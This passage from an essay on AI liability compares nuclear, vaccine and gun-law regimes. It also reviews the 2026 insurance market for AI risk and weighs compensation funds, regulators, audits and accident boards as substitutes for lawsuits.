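| Gun law, 2005 | Bars most suits over criminal misuse | The criminal, in most cases | None for gun design |

US nuclear liability law is the usual model for covering AI catastrophes. The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a small surcharge. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not set aside any money. After a serious enough accident, operators give up most of their defences, so victims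 would not have to prove negligence.

This arrangement gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). By the 1970s they expected about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one every 20,000. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the example still shows that insurers can sometimes price a risk with very little data.

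*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes a weakness in the comparison with AI. The United States has roughly a hundred power reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, whereas thousands of companies may use the same AI model in different ways. Allen cites an industry sketch of a similar scheme for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions. A $30 billion pool would easily compensate the plant's families but would cover only 3% of the trillion-dollar loss.

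**Childhood vaccines** are useful but injure a few people even when the manufacturer has done everything right. After lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market, Congress created a programme that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. It is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. Claimants may reject an award and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they can't sue over a defective design.

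The vaccine programme pays $250,000 for a death. At that rate, the families in the plant case would receive $30 million in total instead of $600 million. The programme also has a list of recognised injuries for each vaccine, and a regulator reviews the product before anyone can sell it. AI has no comparable list and, so far, no federal licence.

The **gun law** most resembles proposals to protect developers from claims over misuse. It created no fund to compensate victims, and the federal consumer safety agency has no authority over guns. One of the law's exceptions allows suits against companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. In 2022, families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to obtain a $73 million settlement from the insurers of the gun maker Remington. In 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to use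 it against American gun makers. The law's effect on gun deaths is hard to measure because it took effect in every state at once. The likeness to AI is weakest where a developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can monitor users and close their accounts, while a gun maker can't see who is holding its gun or disable it.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Most insurers have responded to AI by reducing their exposure. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions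 in force and no replacement cover from state-regulated insurers.

The broadest wording, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the chemical company's policy contained that clause, the insurer could refuse to pay as soon as the families' complaint mentioned the agent. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (quoted in Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Other companies may still be covered, since ordinary liability policies without an exclusion can pay for injuries from an AI defect. But the Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

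Many older insurance policies don't mention AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a small market for policies that expressly cover AI, while coverage under older policies would depend on disputed wording. They relied on insurers' public statements, so their results don't predict whether an insurer would pay a particular claim. The newest problem they identify is dependence on a few models. Insurers rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

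Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI, but the limits are small. Munich Re pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million to customers that pass its certification. The $50 million limit is a twelfth of the $600 million in the plant case.

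AI developers can't buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Anthropic warned investors that the cost of a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

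Developers pass some of the risk to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under such terms, a chemical company that had paid $2 million in that period could generally recover no more than $2 million from the developer, however much it had paid the families.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that existing insurance policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about routine losses, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and model failures could be more closely correlated.

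Whether insurers would make developers safer is also uncertain. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and done little to improve security. Trout admits that some insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He recommends transparency laws and a mutual insurer that the AI developers would own together. A mutual insurer would have a reason to inspect every member, since all of them would pay for one member's accident. But it might accept low standards that suited them all.

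### What could replace the lawsuit

A legal shield can deprive injured people of compensation, reduce the developer's incentive to take care, and prevent evidence from being disclosed through a court. Audits, regulators and compensation funds differ greatly in how well they can make up for each of these losses.

Compensation is the easiest function of liability to replace, because a fund could pay victims faster than a lawsuit would and without proof of fault. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $34 billion in the winter of 2025–26. A 1% levy on that would raise $340 million a year, enough to cover the plant disaster in under two years, but no plausible levy would cover a trillion-dollar loss. The legislature would have to create the fund in the same law as the shield, since developers would have little reason to accept a levy once they had immunity.

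A regulator can replace some of the deterrence that a shield removes. It could order the developer in the worked example to buy the $20 million precaution, regardless of what the developer could afford to pay in damages. For catastrophic risks this is a major advantage over ordinary liability, which Weil himself called "an ineffective mechanism for regulating uninsurable risks" in Noema. But the regulator has to know that the precaution exists. Shavell adds that a company that obeys the rules bears none of the remaining harm, so it still has too much reason to engage in the risky activity. The penalty for disobeying also has to be large enough. A fine of $3 million, the most that current state laws allow, would not persuade a developer to spend $20 million, but a penalty of $1 million a day, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, would exceed the cost of the precaution within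 three weeks.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks developers impose on others. His case is strongest for accidents that a developer can pay for. In those cases, the developer has to look for useful precautions itself, without needing an official to name them in advance. A fund would not give developers the same reason to look for precautions unless careless developers had to contribute more.

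Audits can reveal problems before anyone is hurt, which a lawsuit rarely does. Weil shares the worry that developers will shop for lenient auditors, as banks shopped for lenient credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen, whose paper Fathom helped fund, answers that the state can license auditors and police their independence. Licensing would help prevent conflicts of interest, but it would not establish what counts as a good test of an industrial agent.

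*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) points out that courts often fail to establish what went wrong because cases are settled instead of being investigated by experts. Allen proposes an anonymous database modelled on the one pilots use to report near misses. This would help engineers and insurers, but anonymous reports would not tell the plant's families why their relatives died. An accident board that could demand documents and had to publish its findings could do that, probably better than a lawsuit that ends in a confidential settlement.

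Unlike all of these, a lawsuit lets the families start asking questions without an official's permission. This advantage matters most when the government has its own reasons to keep quiet, as it would after the strike on the clinic.
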